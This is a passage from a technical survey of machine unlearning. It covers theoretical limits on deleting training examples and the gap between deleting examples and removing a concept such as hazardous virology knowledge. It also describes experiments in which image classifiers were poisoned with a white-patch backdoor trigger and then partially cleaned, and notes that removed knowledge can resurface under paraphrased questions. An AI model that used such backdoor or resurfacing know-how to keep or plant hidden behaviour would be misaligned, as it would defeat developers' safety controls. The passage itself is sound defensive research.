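For the threshold learner, suppose 1,000 examples lie on a line with 1,024,000 possible positions, each at a random place in its own stretch of 1,024 positions. The ordinary model is the location of one example within its stretch, which takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. To handle deletions, the model also has to hold the examples behind it. Deleting the leftmost positive exposes the second, deleting the first two exposes the third, and so on. With N possible positions, n examples and requests of up to m deletions, where m is at most n/2, Radić and colleagues prove that a model that supports forget-only unlearning must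 contain at least on the order of

m log(N/n)

bits about the training data, compared with log(N/n) for the ordinary model. For 100 deletions, that is 1,000 bits instead of 10. If the unlearner may return the wrong threshold 1% of the time, the bound falls only to about 982.

Even unlearning methods that work by subtraction need information beyond the trained model. Removing the 8 from the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, requires knowing that there were four numbers. Radić and colleagues build a version of this problem for ridge regression, a strongly convex method that fits one coefficient for each category of example. If a category has equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, its coefficient is zero whether it has two examples or six. When the penalty on large coefficients has a strength of 1, deleting one +1 example should change the coefficient to −1/2 if there were two examples and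 −1/6 if there were six. The fitted coefficients contain no information about which value is correct, so they aren't enough to carry out even a single deletion to the required accuracy.

The theorem doesn't cover learners that store an encoding of their whole dataset inside the model, because they can always recover the retained data and retrain. Language models memorise some of their training text, and two large models trained on different data are unlikely to have the same parameters. Radić and colleagues give a version of the theorem for models that are similar but not identical, and the bound weakens as the models become easier to tell apart. A large network might therefore contain enough information to pass the test. Radić and colleagues don't establish whether a forget-only method could retrieve that information, and they haven't calculated the bound for any modern architecture.

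### Which language-model methods are forget-only

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compares eleven current unlearning methods for language models. The oldest family uses gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to raise the model's loss on the forget set. A second family treats the answers in the forget set as responses to avoid, and includes negative preference optimisation (NPO) and a simplified version, SimNPO. Plain gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are all forget-only. NPO also uses the original model, which a forget-only unlearner already has.

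Other methods add a term that keeps the loss low on a sample of retained data, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. Whether the sample helps depends on where it comes from. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, report that many of these methods use about as much retained text as forget text, on the assumption that generic text is enough to protect the model's general abilities. If the developer uses the same generic text whatever the training set was, the text is in effect part of the algorithm, and the theorem still applies. Such text carries no information about the training set, such as whether the next positive example was 4 or 9.

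A random sample of the actual training data might let the unlearner tell the two datasets apart. But a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including the example that separates them, so the unlearner still cannot distinguish them 99% of the time. This extension of the argument is an inference, since Radić and colleagues treat methods with stand-in data separately. It is most persuasive when the retrained model depends on a few rare examples, as a threshold does. When the model depends on patterns that occur in thousands of documents, a small sample may contain nearly everything the unlearner needs.

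Yu and colleagues found that training order is another obstacle to forget-only methods. Developers train language models in stages, and forget-only methods usually run without a record of the order. Yu and colleagues studied two linear regression models that fitted the same two datasets in opposite orders, then ran gradient ascent on both with the same forget set. In the directions that the forget set covers, each step multiplies the difference between the models by a factor greater than one. If that factor is 1.1, fifty steps turn a difference of 0.01 into 1.17. They conclude that the two models can't both end up close to the same retrained model.

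The theorem still holds for long runs if each training order has its own retrained reference. The two references stay a fixed distance apart while the models keep separating, so at least one model must eventually move far from its own reference. However, developers avoid long runs because gradient ascent eventually ruins a model.

The only evidence for short runs is experimental. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, varying only when the forget set appeared. After identical unlearning, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20% between training orders in some models. The experiment shows that the result depends on training order, but it had no retrained models for comparison, so it does not show how far any model was from its target.

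### Requests to remove a whole topic

In the proof by Regehr and colleagues, the deletion request removes every example that contains a signal and leaves data that would look the same whatever the signal had been. A developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of dangerous virology is deliberately trying to make the same kind of request. A common objection to worst-case bounds is that real users don't coordinate, and hundreds of unrelated people withdrawing their records are unlikely to produce such a request. That objection doesn't apply when one developer chooses what to remove.

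One of Radić and colleagues' constructions also fits this description. It uses a set of rules in which two examples are always enough to identify any rule. The forget set contains three copies of the two examples that identify rule A, and the rest of the dataset is two examples that identify some other rule. Rule A makes at most two errors on the whole dataset, while the other rule makes at least three, so a learner that minimises errors returns rule A, whichever rule the other two examples support. Once the forget set is deleted, the learner returns the other rule, which the original model gave no sign of. But hazardous text is a tiny minority of a language model's training data, so it doesn't override the rest as the forget set does here.

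Radić and colleagues also cite work by Youssef Allouah and others on unlearning requests for data from a different distribution than the rest. These requests can be harder to handle than retraining in some regimes, while simple methods do well on typical requests. Regehr and colleagues have since found and corrected an error in one of that work's accuracy proofs.

The comparison with a topic holds only if the developer can list the whole topic. In the earlier example of the proof's hard dataset, about 200 of 10,000 examples carry the signal, and the true average is 0.02 times the hidden vector. A request that covers all 200 removes all information about the vector, and the squared error is 0.0004 for a vector of length 1. If the request covers only 20, retraining on the remaining data, which includes the other 180, recovers an average of about 0.018 times the vector. The squared error is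 then about a hundred times smaller, but the model has kept nearly all of the knowledge. The bound is severe only if the forget set is close to the complete concept set, which developers of language models rarely have. When they do have it, much of the lost accuracy is on the topic they wanted to remove.

The theorists make narrower claims. Regehr and colleagues leave non-convex problems open. Radić and colleagues note that methods for language models aim at a weaker standard than matching a retrained model, and they don't settle whether a model could meet that standard while memorising much less. Yu and colleagues do draw a conclusion about language models. They call the retrained model "an ill-posed target for local unlearning algorithms", where "local" means forget-only.

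Yu and colleagues come closest to concept-level removal in a small experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded unsafe answers, and then unlearned one of the two answers. Only that wording became less likely in four of six training orders, while both became less likely in the other two. They conclude that it is "difficult to guarantee the complete removal of unsafe content in practical safety training". The experiment covered only one model and 40 prompts, and the unlearned material came from fine-tuning. Neither they nor the others prove a limit on removing a body of knowledge from a language model, so applying the bounds to that task is an inference.

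### A weaker guarantee

Lu and colleagues object to the definition of unlearning that the bounds depend on, which compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. That comparison makes sense if an attacker could obtain all the retained data and rerun the training. They consider this unrealistic because nobody can steal data that a system neither used nor stored.

In their example, a developer trains on a random 1,000 of a million examples and discards the rest. If one of the 1,000 people asks for deletion, the developer retrains on the other 999. This violates the usual definition of unlearning, because a fresh run on the original million without that person's example would have drawn a new sample of 1,000. But neither the model nor the stored data contains anything from the deleted person.

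Lu and colleagues therefore compare everything the system stores after a deletion, including the model, any saved examples and any statistics. Under system-aware unlearning, every dataset S must have a subset S′, fixed before any deletion request arrives. After the system learns from S and deletes a set of examples U, its state must be hard to tell from its state after learning from S′∖U alone. The usual guarantee is the special case in which S′ is the whole dataset.

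This removes the impossibility for thresholds. The leftmost-positive learner depends on a single example, so S′ can be {3} for both datasets. After the 3 is deleted, S′ is empty, and the unlearner returns whatever the learner returns with no positive examples. The guarantee now permits this answer to be the same for both datasets, but the answer is useless because the threshold should be 4 or 9, depending on the dataset. A learner that stored the ten leftmost positives could delete any nine of them and still return the right threshold. The developer still has to store more to allow more deletions, but now does so to keep the model accurate rather than to meet the guarantee.

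For linear classifiers, Lu and colleagues choose S′ with an algorithm that keeps an example only if it points in a direction that earlier examples haven't covered well. This takes much less storage than exact unlearning under the usual definition, which would need the full dataset. On about 249,000 shopping records, their method stored 13.1% of the data and handled 80,000 deletions in 58 seconds, while retraining took 579 seconds. The deleted records all had the same label, and accuracy remained comparable to that of retraining.

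Removing a rare topic would be a less favourable case for this algorithm. Most deletions require no work because they fall outside S′, but the algorithm deliberately keeps examples in uncommon directions. Lu and colleagues point out that requests concentrated in those directions use up the deletion capacity soonest. The approach also depends on a learner that needs only a small part of its data, whereas pretraining uses every document. If the developer trains on the whole corpus and keeps it, S′ is the whole corpus and the usual definition applies again.

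Lu and colleagues prove that S′∖U reveals no more about the deleted examples than all the retained data would. This guarantee protects the deleted examples only if the retained data reveal little about them. When the deleted examples contain knowledge that appears in many documents, the retained data reveal a great deal about them.

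## The case that the bounds address a different problem

The deletion bounds apply to methods that imitate a model retrained without the forget set. A developer who wants a language model to lose a body of knowledge usually needs to imitate a different model, which may be far from the retrained one. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two problems and often judge methods for one by the standards of the other. They don't discuss deletion capacity, but it relies on the definition they assign to example deletion.

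### Two targets for the same forget set

Triantafillou and colleagues call example deletion "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing concepts. The names follow the difference between training, which lowers a model's error on a finite list of examples, and learning, which lowers its error on new examples from the same source. A model that memorises its training data and does no better on anything else has trained without learning. Similarly, untraining undoes the effect of the listed examples, while unlearning has to generalise from them to unlisted ones.

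C denotes the complete concept set, and S, U and A still denote the training data, the forget set and the learner. In this notation, the two definitions differ in one place.

| | Example deletion ("untraining") | Concept-level removal ("unlearning") |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearner receives | The model A(S), the forget set U and the data S | The same |
| The result should be hard to tell from | A(S∖U) | A(S∖C) |
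| Relation between the sets | U is any part of S | U is a sample of C, and C is part of S |
| Measure of closeness | The (ε, δ) inequality | Left open |

Triantafillou and colleagues describe their definition of concept-level removal as a sketch. One difficulty is that the target depends on C, but the unlearner doesn't receive C and can't determine it from U alone. Fifty papers about how coronaviruses enter human cells could be a sample of the literature on coronaviruses or on all of virology, and each choice gives a different retrained model.

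Under the definition of unlearning, this ambiguity limits how well any method can do. Suppose a model retrained without the coronavirus papers gets a question about influenza wrong 1% of the time, while a model retrained without any virology gets it wrong 75% of the time, as it would by guessing among four options. An unlearner that sees only the fifty papers behaves the same way in both cases. To be within ε of both targets, with δ = 0, it would need 75% to be at most e^(2ε) times 1%, so ε would have to be at least about 2.2. No method can therefore stay close to both targets unless the developer also tells it which concept to remove.

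Unlearning methods can also remove a broader concept than the forget set covers. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work in which a model trained to forget the steps for committing theft could also lose the steps for making a bomb. They describe the method as removing the ability to give harmful answers in general.

Yoon and colleagues draw the same distinction but swap the names, reserving "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified forget set and preferring words such as suppression, editing and alignment for the rest. The two groups also disagree about the target of concept-level removal, which is still a retrained model for Triantafillou and colleagues but, for Yoon and colleagues, is a policy the developer chooses about what the model should do. Yoon and colleagues place the WMDP benchmark in this category because lower scores on its hazardous questions don't correspond to deleting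 any well-defined part of the training data.

### What exact deletion does to a model

Exact deletion can change a model a great deal or not at all, depending on two properties of the forget set. The first is self-influence, which Vitaly Feldman defined in 2020 as a memorisation score. It is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives an example its training label, minus the same probability for a model trained on everything except that example. For example, if a picture of a cat is labelled "chair", and a model trained on it gives that label 95% of the time while a model trained without it does so 1% of the time, the score is 0.94. The second, cross-influence, is the same difference measured on a different example, so it shows how much training on one example affects predictions on another.

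Triantafillou and colleagues list three outcomes for a model after perfect deletion:

- If the forget set has low self-influence and low cross-influence, the model doesn't change. One more news report of a well-known election result would be an example.
- If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, the model loses the forget set and nothing else. This could happen with a telephone number that appears in a single document.
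- If both are high, the model loses the forget set and also gets worse on other examples. Deleting the only manual for an obscure programming language might have this effect, since the model would then struggle with programs written in it.

The worst-case bounds concern forget sets with high cross-influence. In the coin example, deleting 100 ones changed the model's prediction for every future flip. The forget set in Regehr and colleagues' proof also has high cross-influence, because its few examples are the only ones that contain the signal.

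After concept-level removal, the model should predict the forget set no better than a model that never saw the concept, whatever the influence scores. If the forget set has low influence of both kinds, example deletion requires no change to the model, but concept-level removal may require a large one.

### A fact that appears in 10,000 documents

Suppose a fact appears in 10,000 training documents and the forget set contains 1,000 of them. The reference model is retrained on the other 9,000 and will almost certainly learn the fact from them. A perfect deletion, with ε = δ = 0, therefore produces a model that still contains the fact. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about duplicates and paraphrases.

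Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes, from which a developer deletes two circles and a star. After example deletion, the model still recognises the deleted circles, because the data contain many other circles. It no longer recognises the star, because the data contained few stars. If the developer instead removes the concept "circle or star", the model fails on all circles and stars but still recognises the other shapes.

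Repetition makes it easier to delete individual examples but harder to remove a concept. Suppose, for illustration, that a model learns a fact once it has seen it in 100 documents. To remove the fact, a developer would have to find and delete more than 20 documents if it appears in 120, and more than 9,900 if it appears in 10,000. But a reference model retrained without any 1,000 of those 10,000 documents would be nearly the same as the original, so leaving the original alone comes close to correctly deleting those 1,000.

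Influence scores won't help the developer find the rest. The 10,000 documents together are the model's only source for the fact, but each has almost no influence by itself, since the model would learn the same thing from the other 9,999.

The two goals can also conflict. Suppose the reference trained on the 9,000 documents answers a four-option question about the fact wrongly 1% of the time. A developer who wants a model that does no better than chance needs it to be wrong 75% of the time, which is 75 times as often as the reference. With δ = 0, that model can't satisfy the deletion guarantee for any ε below ln 75, or about 4.3.

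Each bound gives the accuracy a method must lose if it satisfies the guarantee with a small ε. A method that removes the fact when given a sample of 1,000 documents has to violate the guarantee, so the bound for 1,000 deletions doesn't constrain it. This is the strongest reason to think that the bounds address a different problem.

The same difference affects how researchers should test a method. A common test of deletion is a membership inference attack, which tries to infer whether a given example was in a model's training data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that such an attack might fail on every document in the forget set, as it should after a good deletion, and still succeed on other documents about the same topic. They also discuss experiments in which models stopped producing the exact sentences that gradient ascent or NPO had targeted, but produced paraphrases of them. That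 is a failure if the developer wanted to remove the knowledge, but may not be if the developer wanted to delete only those sentences.

### Private training and general knowledge

The two tasks are especially different for a privately trained model. Its developer can delete one document without changing the model, yet the model can know anything general in its data. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that the model would have to change substantially before it resembled one with no knowledge of the concept.

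Differential privacy limits how well a model can learn a fact that appears in only a few documents. If k documents carry a fact and each has a guarantee of ε, with δ = 0, then including all of them can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(kε). Cutting the model's errors on a four-option question from 75% to 1% reduces them by a factor of 75, so kε must be at least 4.3. With ε = 0.1 per document, the model can learn a fact this well only if at least 44 documents carry it. A fact in 10,000 documents is far above this minimum, though the inequality doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it.

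Larger deletion requests need stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 per document, the total for a forget set of 1,000 documents is 100. To keep the total at 1, the developer would have to train with ε = 0.001 per document. The model could still learn a fact that appears in at least 4,318 documents, such as the one in the example, and it would satisfy the deletion guarantee for all 1,000 documents without any update.

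If the guarantee covered all 10,000 documents, the total ε for the complete concept set would be 1. The model then couldn't reduce its errors by a factor of 75, so it couldn't have learned the fact well. Under these assumptions, a privately trained model can satisfy the deletion guarantee and still know the fact only if the forget set contains less than about 23% of the complete concept set. This calculation ignores the damage from the noise, which at ε = 0.001 per document could be severe enough to stop the model from learning much.

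### Knowledge that has no clear set of documents

The example assumed that someone could count the documents that carry a fact. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, doubt that this makes sense for language models. They note that unlearning began as a well-defined task with exact solutions, on datasets of separate examples such as labelled photographs. Internet text has no clear boundaries between data points, and similar or identical passages appear in many places. A model might know much of the plot of Harry Potter from Wikipedia and reviews without training on the books. They conclude that nobody can define the removal of a concept in terms of the influence of specific data points.

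This also makes the meaning of m, the number of deletions in every bound, less clear. Suppose a thousand forum posts each quote a page of a novel. A request to delete the novel could mean deleting one document or 1,001, and the theory doesn't specify which. With a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1 per document, the guarantee for the request is 0.1 if it covers one document and about 100 if it covers all 1,001.

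Even when the target is a single fact, it is unclear exactly what a model must forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

However, Rando and colleagues think researchers who want scientific understanding should work on well-defined sub-problems, even artificial ones, because progress on them is measurable. Example deletion on convex losses is one such problem. Their objection applies to treating a result about it as a result about removing concepts.

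*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes observed information, which the training data state outright, from latent information, which a model can derive from them. If one document reports that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. No document states this, so a deletion request can't list it. Complex combinations of observed and latent information make up what the paper calls higher-order concepts, such as "Spiderman" or the ability to reason mathematically.

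Their example about hazardous knowledge is a school chemistry course, from which a reader could derive the formulas of toxic molecules. This problem is harder than that of repeated facts, because even a developer who found every document that states those formulas could retrain without them and get a model that works the formulas out from the rest. Deleting all school chemistry would remove the premises, but also much that the developer wants to keep. The definition by Triantafillou and colleagues avoids this problem only if C includes the documents from which the model could infer the formulas, and then C may cover most of chemistry.

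The chemistry case is a thought experiment, and Bogen and colleagues don't test how often models make such inferences. They do give an example from an existing image generator, CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World. The example is therefore better evidence that developers struggle to find the complete concept set than that models infer what no document contains.

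Bogen and colleagues also note that a model that has lost a fact but kept its general ability can reason about the fact once a user supplies it in a prompt. Retraining with the complete concept set removed wouldn't prevent this, so even a perfect match to A(S∖C) limits only what the model knows without the prompt. They expect most methods for generative models to make unwanted outputs less likely without removing the underlying information, and think such methods have more in common with alignment than with unlearning.

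### Early experiments with incomplete forget sets

The clearest early test of an incomplete forget set comes from image classifiers. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who learns after training that someone has tampered with the data but can identify only some of the affected images. It assumes the identified images are a random sample of the affected ones, as they would be if the developer had carefully checked a random part of the dataset.

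They tampered with the data in two ways. In the poisoning test, they turned 0.3% of an image's pixels white in the bottom right corner and relabelled the image as class zero, so the model learned to put any image with the white patch in that class. In the confusion test, they took two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swapped the labels on half of the images in each. In the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they altered 1% of the training images, or 500, except in the confusion test on CIFAR-10, where they altered 10%. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the altered images and measured accuracy on new images of the affected kind.

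One of the methods was full retraining without the identified images, which is exact example deletion. It worked well when the developer had identified every altered image. In the poisoning test, it brought no improvement when the developer had identified less than 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain in the training data, which is enough to preserve the effect. In the confusion test, the results of retraining improved steadily as the identified share rose. The methods that approximate retraining also did poorly on poisoned images in these two datasets.

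This result supports the distinction between the two tasks more directly than a failure by an approximate method would, because retraining met the deletion definition perfectly and still left the model with the unwanted behaviour. Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining is not the right standard when the forget set is incomplete, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about its own setting.

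One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining. Developed by Jack Foster and others, it shrinks parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retained data. It removed the effect of the poisoning with only 10% of the altered images identified. To do so, it must have departed from the retrained reference, so removing more than the listed examples is possible in at least one case. It also lowered accuracy on unaffected images, by about 9 percentage points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and by about 3 points from 73.8% on CIFAR-100. It brought no improvement in the confusion test.

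Goel and colleagues trace the difference to where the networks store the two effects. A few parameters were up to 800 times as important to the poisoned images as to the rest, so shrinking them removed the link between the white patch and class zero. In the confusion test, no parameter reached a ratio of 200, and the effect seems to be spread across many parameters. A method that relies on finding a few unusual parameters would probably have trouble with any knowledge spread out in this way.

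These experiments are limited evidence about language models because they used small classifiers and artificial tampering. They also removed false labels, which should make a model more accurate, whereas removing true knowledge makes it less accurate on that topic. A mistaken label can also be easier to remove than a fact. On a medical dataset with only two classes, one otherwise weak method did well because moving away from the wrong label always led to the right one.

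Goel and colleagues also explain why this problem needs its own theory. When the developer knows the complete forget set, retraining would solve the problem, so the only difficulty is compute. With a partial set, the developer also has to infer which other examples belong to it. Whether this is possible depends on how many examples the developer has, how many dimensions the data have, and how hard the affected examples are to recognise. They note that existing results in learning theory suggest the inference may be impossible for small samples and subtle changes in high dimensions. Concept-level removal may therefore have worst-case limits too, which would depend on the share of the concept set that the developer has found. Triantafillou and colleagues list the size of that share as an open question.

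### When the forget set is complete

The two definitions coincide when the forget set contains the whole concept set, as it does in some real requests. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. The developer knows exactly which file to delete. If the file made the model better at mathematics in general, and a model retrained without it would lack that improvement, a correct deletion must remove the improvement too. It is not enough for the model to refuse the questions in the file while still solving other hard problems.

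The theory then applies with a larger m. In a corpus of ten million documents, deleting 1,000 makes (m/n)² equal to 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the 1/n sampling error in Regehr and colleagues' rate. Deleting all 10,000 documents that carry the fact makes it 10⁻⁶, ten times the sampling error. These figures leave out constants and assume a strongly convex loss, so they show only how the penalty grows when a developer finds the rest of the concept set.

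A developer can't avoid the larger value by listing fewer documents and leaving the unlearner to infer the others. The lower bound by Regehr and colleagues depends on how the unlearner's output compares with that of a run without the removed examples, regardless of where the unlearner got its instructions. If a method matches a model trained without C, as a small ε would require, the bound for all of C applies to it on the problems that their theorem covers, even if the forget set contained only a tenth of C. The bounds therefore do address a different problem in terms of the number of documents in the forget set, but this doesn't show that concept-level removal is free of such limits. The same comparison applies to data filtering, which approximates A(S∖C) by leaving documents out before pretraining.

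This reply requires C to exist, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that sometimes it may not. Their definition covers only concepts for which some well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful model to compare with. Their counterexample is edge detection, the ability to find outlines in an image, which a network may learn from many different pictures. If C had to include every picture that contributes, S∖C could be almost empty and the target would be close to an untrained network. They exclude such capabilities from their paper's scope and suggest that removing them may require other definitions. One candidate, by Youssef Allouah and others, replaces the list of documents with two distributions of data, one to move away from and one to stay close to.

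Hazardous knowledge probably includes both kinds. The sequence of a particular virus appears in a fairly definite set of documents, at least in principle. The skill of working out why a laboratory procedure failed may come from biology textbooks, forum posts about unrelated experiments and general practice in reasoning, so it is hard to say which documents a developer would leave out to produce the reference model. For a skill like that, there is no well-defined retrained model to match, whichever of the two definitions a theorem uses.

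## Whether lost accuracy is a cost or the goal

Deletion capacity limits how much worse a model may become on fresh data from the original distribution. For a language model, that distribution includes the hazardous text whose content the developer wants to remove from the model. Removing this knowledge raises the model's test loss, and the increase counts as damage under deletion capacity.

### Splitting the test distribution

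Suppose a share π of the original distribution D is hazardous. With H for the hazardous part and B for the benign part,

D = (1 − π)B + πH.

The test loss of a model with parameters w splits in the same way, F(w) = (1 − π)F_B(w) + πF_H(w), where F_B is the average loss on fresh benign examples and F_H the average loss on fresh hazardous ones. Deletion capacity limits the excess of F(w) as a whole to 0.01, and a model with the lowest F(w) usually has to know the hazardous material. A developer removing that material needs F_B to stay low and F_H to rise to the level of a model that never saw it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning for language models in this way, as "the targeted removal of specific knowledge while preserving all other capabilities". Existing benchmarks overstate F_H because, according to the same paper, they miss knowledge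 that resurfaces when someone asks a paraphrased or indirect question.

To see how the two standards differ, suppose the loss is the error rate and the best model gets 1% of all questions wrong. An ideal unlearned model still gets 1% of the benign questions wrong, but it gets 75% of the hazardous ones wrong, the rate for guessing among four options. Its excess risk is 0.74π, where π is the hazardous share of the distribution. If that share is 0.1%, the excess risk is 0.00074, well below the limit of 0.01. If the share is more than about 1.4%, the model exceeds the limit even though it is what the developer asked for. A method that left all the hazardous knowledge in place and raised benign errors from 1% to 1.9% would stay within the limit.

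Hazardous text is a tiny part of pretraining data, so deletion capacity would barely depend on whether a language model still had the hazardous knowledge. The definition of deletion capacity matters more for the lower bound, where all of the unavoidable error comes from the deleted part of the distribution.

### The hard request from the developer's side

In the hard problem that Regehr and colleagues constructed, most examples are zero, a few equal a hidden vector v, and the request deletes every non-zero example. The model is an estimate of the average. In the earlier case, 2% of the 10,000 examples are non-zero. If v has length 1, the zeros are the benign data and the copies of v are the hazardous data, the squared errors are as follows.

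| Model | Benign loss | Hazardous loss | Loss on the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, w = 0.02v | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 |
| After the deletion, w = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0200 |

The deletion raises the loss on the whole distribution by 0.0004, an increase that the theorem shows is unavoidable, up to constants. A developer who wanted the model to lose v would see no downside, since the second model does better on the benign data and worse on the hazardous data.

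The guarantee also ensures the ignorance that this developer wants, but only if ε is small compared with the number of parameters and the request covers the complete concept set. With 100 parameters, there are at least 2^99 possible vectors more than half a unit apart. Since all of them leave the same dataset of zeros after deletion, the unlearner's chance of returning a model closer to the right answer than to any of the others is at most e^ε/2^99 when δ = 0, averaged over the vectors. This bound is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ at ε = 1, but it reaches 1 when ε is about 69 and then no longer restricts the unlearner.

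The same loss of accuracy is harmful when the deleted examples are not hazardous. In the coin example, 100 people who had flipped ones withdrew their data, but future flips will still include ones, and the developer still wants to predict them. The formula is the same in both cases, but the lost accuracy counts as damage only if the developer wants the model to do well on examples like the deleted ones.

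### Forget data from outside the test distribution

*The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) builds this difference into its definition of accuracy. In its in-distribution objective, which is the one used for deletion capacity, the forget set comes from D like the rest of the training data. In its out-of-distribution objective, the n − m retained examples come from D and the forget set can be anything. Both objectives measure accuracy on D, but in the second, D describes only the data that the developer keeps. If D is the benign distribution B and the forget set is the hazardous text, not knowing the hazardous text doesn't lower the model's measured accuracy.

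For strongly convex losses, measuring error only on benign data removes the penalty for retraining. With n training examples and m deletions, the in-distribution error is of order 1/n + (m/n)². Under the benign-only objective, the retained examples are an ordinary random sample from the benign distribution, so retraining has only the sampling error of a smaller dataset, of order 1/(n − m). With a million examples and 100,000 deletions, ignoring constants, the in-distribution error is about 0.01 and the benign-only error is about 0.000001. No lower bound with an (m/n)² term can therefore hold for the benign-only objective, and the developer can delete hazardous examples as long as enough benign ones remain to train on.

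This result requires the retained data to be a clean sample of benign text. If the developer has found only part of the complete concept set, the retained data still contain hazardous examples. If a keyword filter deletes vaccine papers along with weapons papers, the retained data no longer represent benign text, and the in-distribution penalty returns for the vaccine papers. If these make up 1% of the benign data, the penalty is of order 0.01², or 0.0001. The objective no longer penalizes the loss of hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't ensure that the knowledge is gone, because it only requires the model to match a retrained model, not to be ignorant of the forget set.

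#### The correction to the accuracy proof

Allouah and colleagues also gave an in-distribution guarantee for a method known as a warm start, but Regehr and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof effectively treated the slope of the loss on fresh data as zero at the training minimum, but the two losses can have different minima. Suppose 100 flips of a fair coin give 52 ones. The training loss is lowest at an estimate of 0.52, while the loss on fresh flips is lowest at 0.5 and has a slope of 0.04 at 0.52. The term that the proof dropped grows in proportion to the distance the unlearner moves the model, and the term it kept grows with the square of that distance, so the dropped term can be larger when the distance is short.

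In their corrected proof, Regehr and colleagues add up distances instead. They bound the distance from the unlearner's output to the retained-data minimum, from there to the full-data minimum, and from there to the best model for the distribution. Because the loss is smooth, the excess risk is at most proportional to the square of the total distance. The resulting bound is the retraining rate, 1/n + (m/n)², multiplied by the condition number and other constants, plus terms for inexact optimisation and the added noise. Solving for m gives a capacity of order n√α for a permitted excess risk α, apart from a factor that depends on the condition number, so the main in-distribution claim still holds. Regehr and colleagues note that the original authors have also corrected the proof in a later preprint.

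The correction covers only in-distribution requests. The same argument also works for the out-of-distribution objective, where it needs only two distances, from the output to the retained-data minimum and from that minimum to the best model. It gives twice the bound that Allouah and colleagues stated.

#### One unusual example can make deletion slow

With accuracy no longer the obstacle, the remaining difficulty is the compute that deletion takes. In the warm-start method, the developer keeps the dataset and trains the model close to its minimum. When a deletion request arrives, the developer continues training from there on the retained data, then adds a little noise to hide the remaining error. The method's in-distribution capacity does not shrink as the number of parameters grows. Allouah and colleagues present this as answering a question that Sekhari and colleagues left open, but the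 warm-start method reads the retained data, so the question is still open for methods that store only statistics.

A single out-of-distribution example can make a warm start useless. Suppose 999 numbers average 5 and one more number is 1,000,000, so the average of all 1,000 is about 1,005. After the 1,000,000 is deleted, the warm start begins about 1,000 units from the right answer, while training from scratch at zero would begin 5 units away. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for some strongly convex losses, one example can move the minimum by any distance.

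Their remedy is to change how the developer first trains the model. At each step, the algorithm computes n gradients, which show how each example pushes the parameters. For each parameter, it discards the m largest and m smallest values and averages the rest. The time for a later deletion then no longer depends on how strange the forget set is. The guarantee covers at most a third of the data, and less for badly conditioned problems (about 2.4% with a condition number of 100). In a synthetic regression with 1,000 examples, where the researchers shifted the labels of the forget set, the ordinary warm start could take ten times as long.

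On the hard problem above, this training would discard all 200 non-zero examples among the 10,000, so the model would never learn v. That suits a developer who considers v hazardous. But trimming removes whatever is rare, so a model would also fail to learn rare benign knowledge, such as a programming language described in a single manual.

### When benign and hazardous inputs overlap

So far, removal has not increased the benign loss, because the goal was to match a model retrained on benign data alone. The benign loss rises when the developer wants the model to know less than that. In a constructed example, a linear model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). The benign input is e₁ = (1, 0), with a target of 1. The hazardous input is (0.9, 0.436), also with a target of 1. It has length 1, and its cosine with e₁ is ρ = 0.9. The cosine measures how closely two directions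 agree, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones.

The model trained on both inputs has weights (1, 0.23) and predicts 1 for each. The model retrained on the benign input alone, with a tiny penalty on large weights, has weights (1, 0) and still predicts 0.9 on the hazardous one. Deleting all the hazardous data lowers that prediction by only 0.1, because training on the benign data is enough to produce the remaining 0.9.

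Forcing the hazardous prediction to 0 while keeping the benign one at 1 requires the weights (1, −2.06). The prediction on e₁ does not change, so a test on e₁ alone would show no damage. But another benign input of length 1, at (0.975, 0.224), lies halfway in angle between e₁ and the hazardous input. The retrained model predicts 0.97 for it, while the forced model predicts 0.51. For an input equally far from e₁ on the other side, the prediction rises from 0.97 to 1.44.

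When ρ = 0, the hazardous input is (0, 1) and the retrained model already predicts 0 on it, so forcing that prediction to 0 loses no more accuracy than retraining does. In general, forcing the prediction to 0 lowers the halfway prediction by ρ/(2 cos(θ/2)), where θ is the angle between the two inputs.

| Cosine ρ | Hazardous prediction after retraining | Second weight that forces it to 0 | Halfway input after retraining | Halfway input after forcing |
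|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
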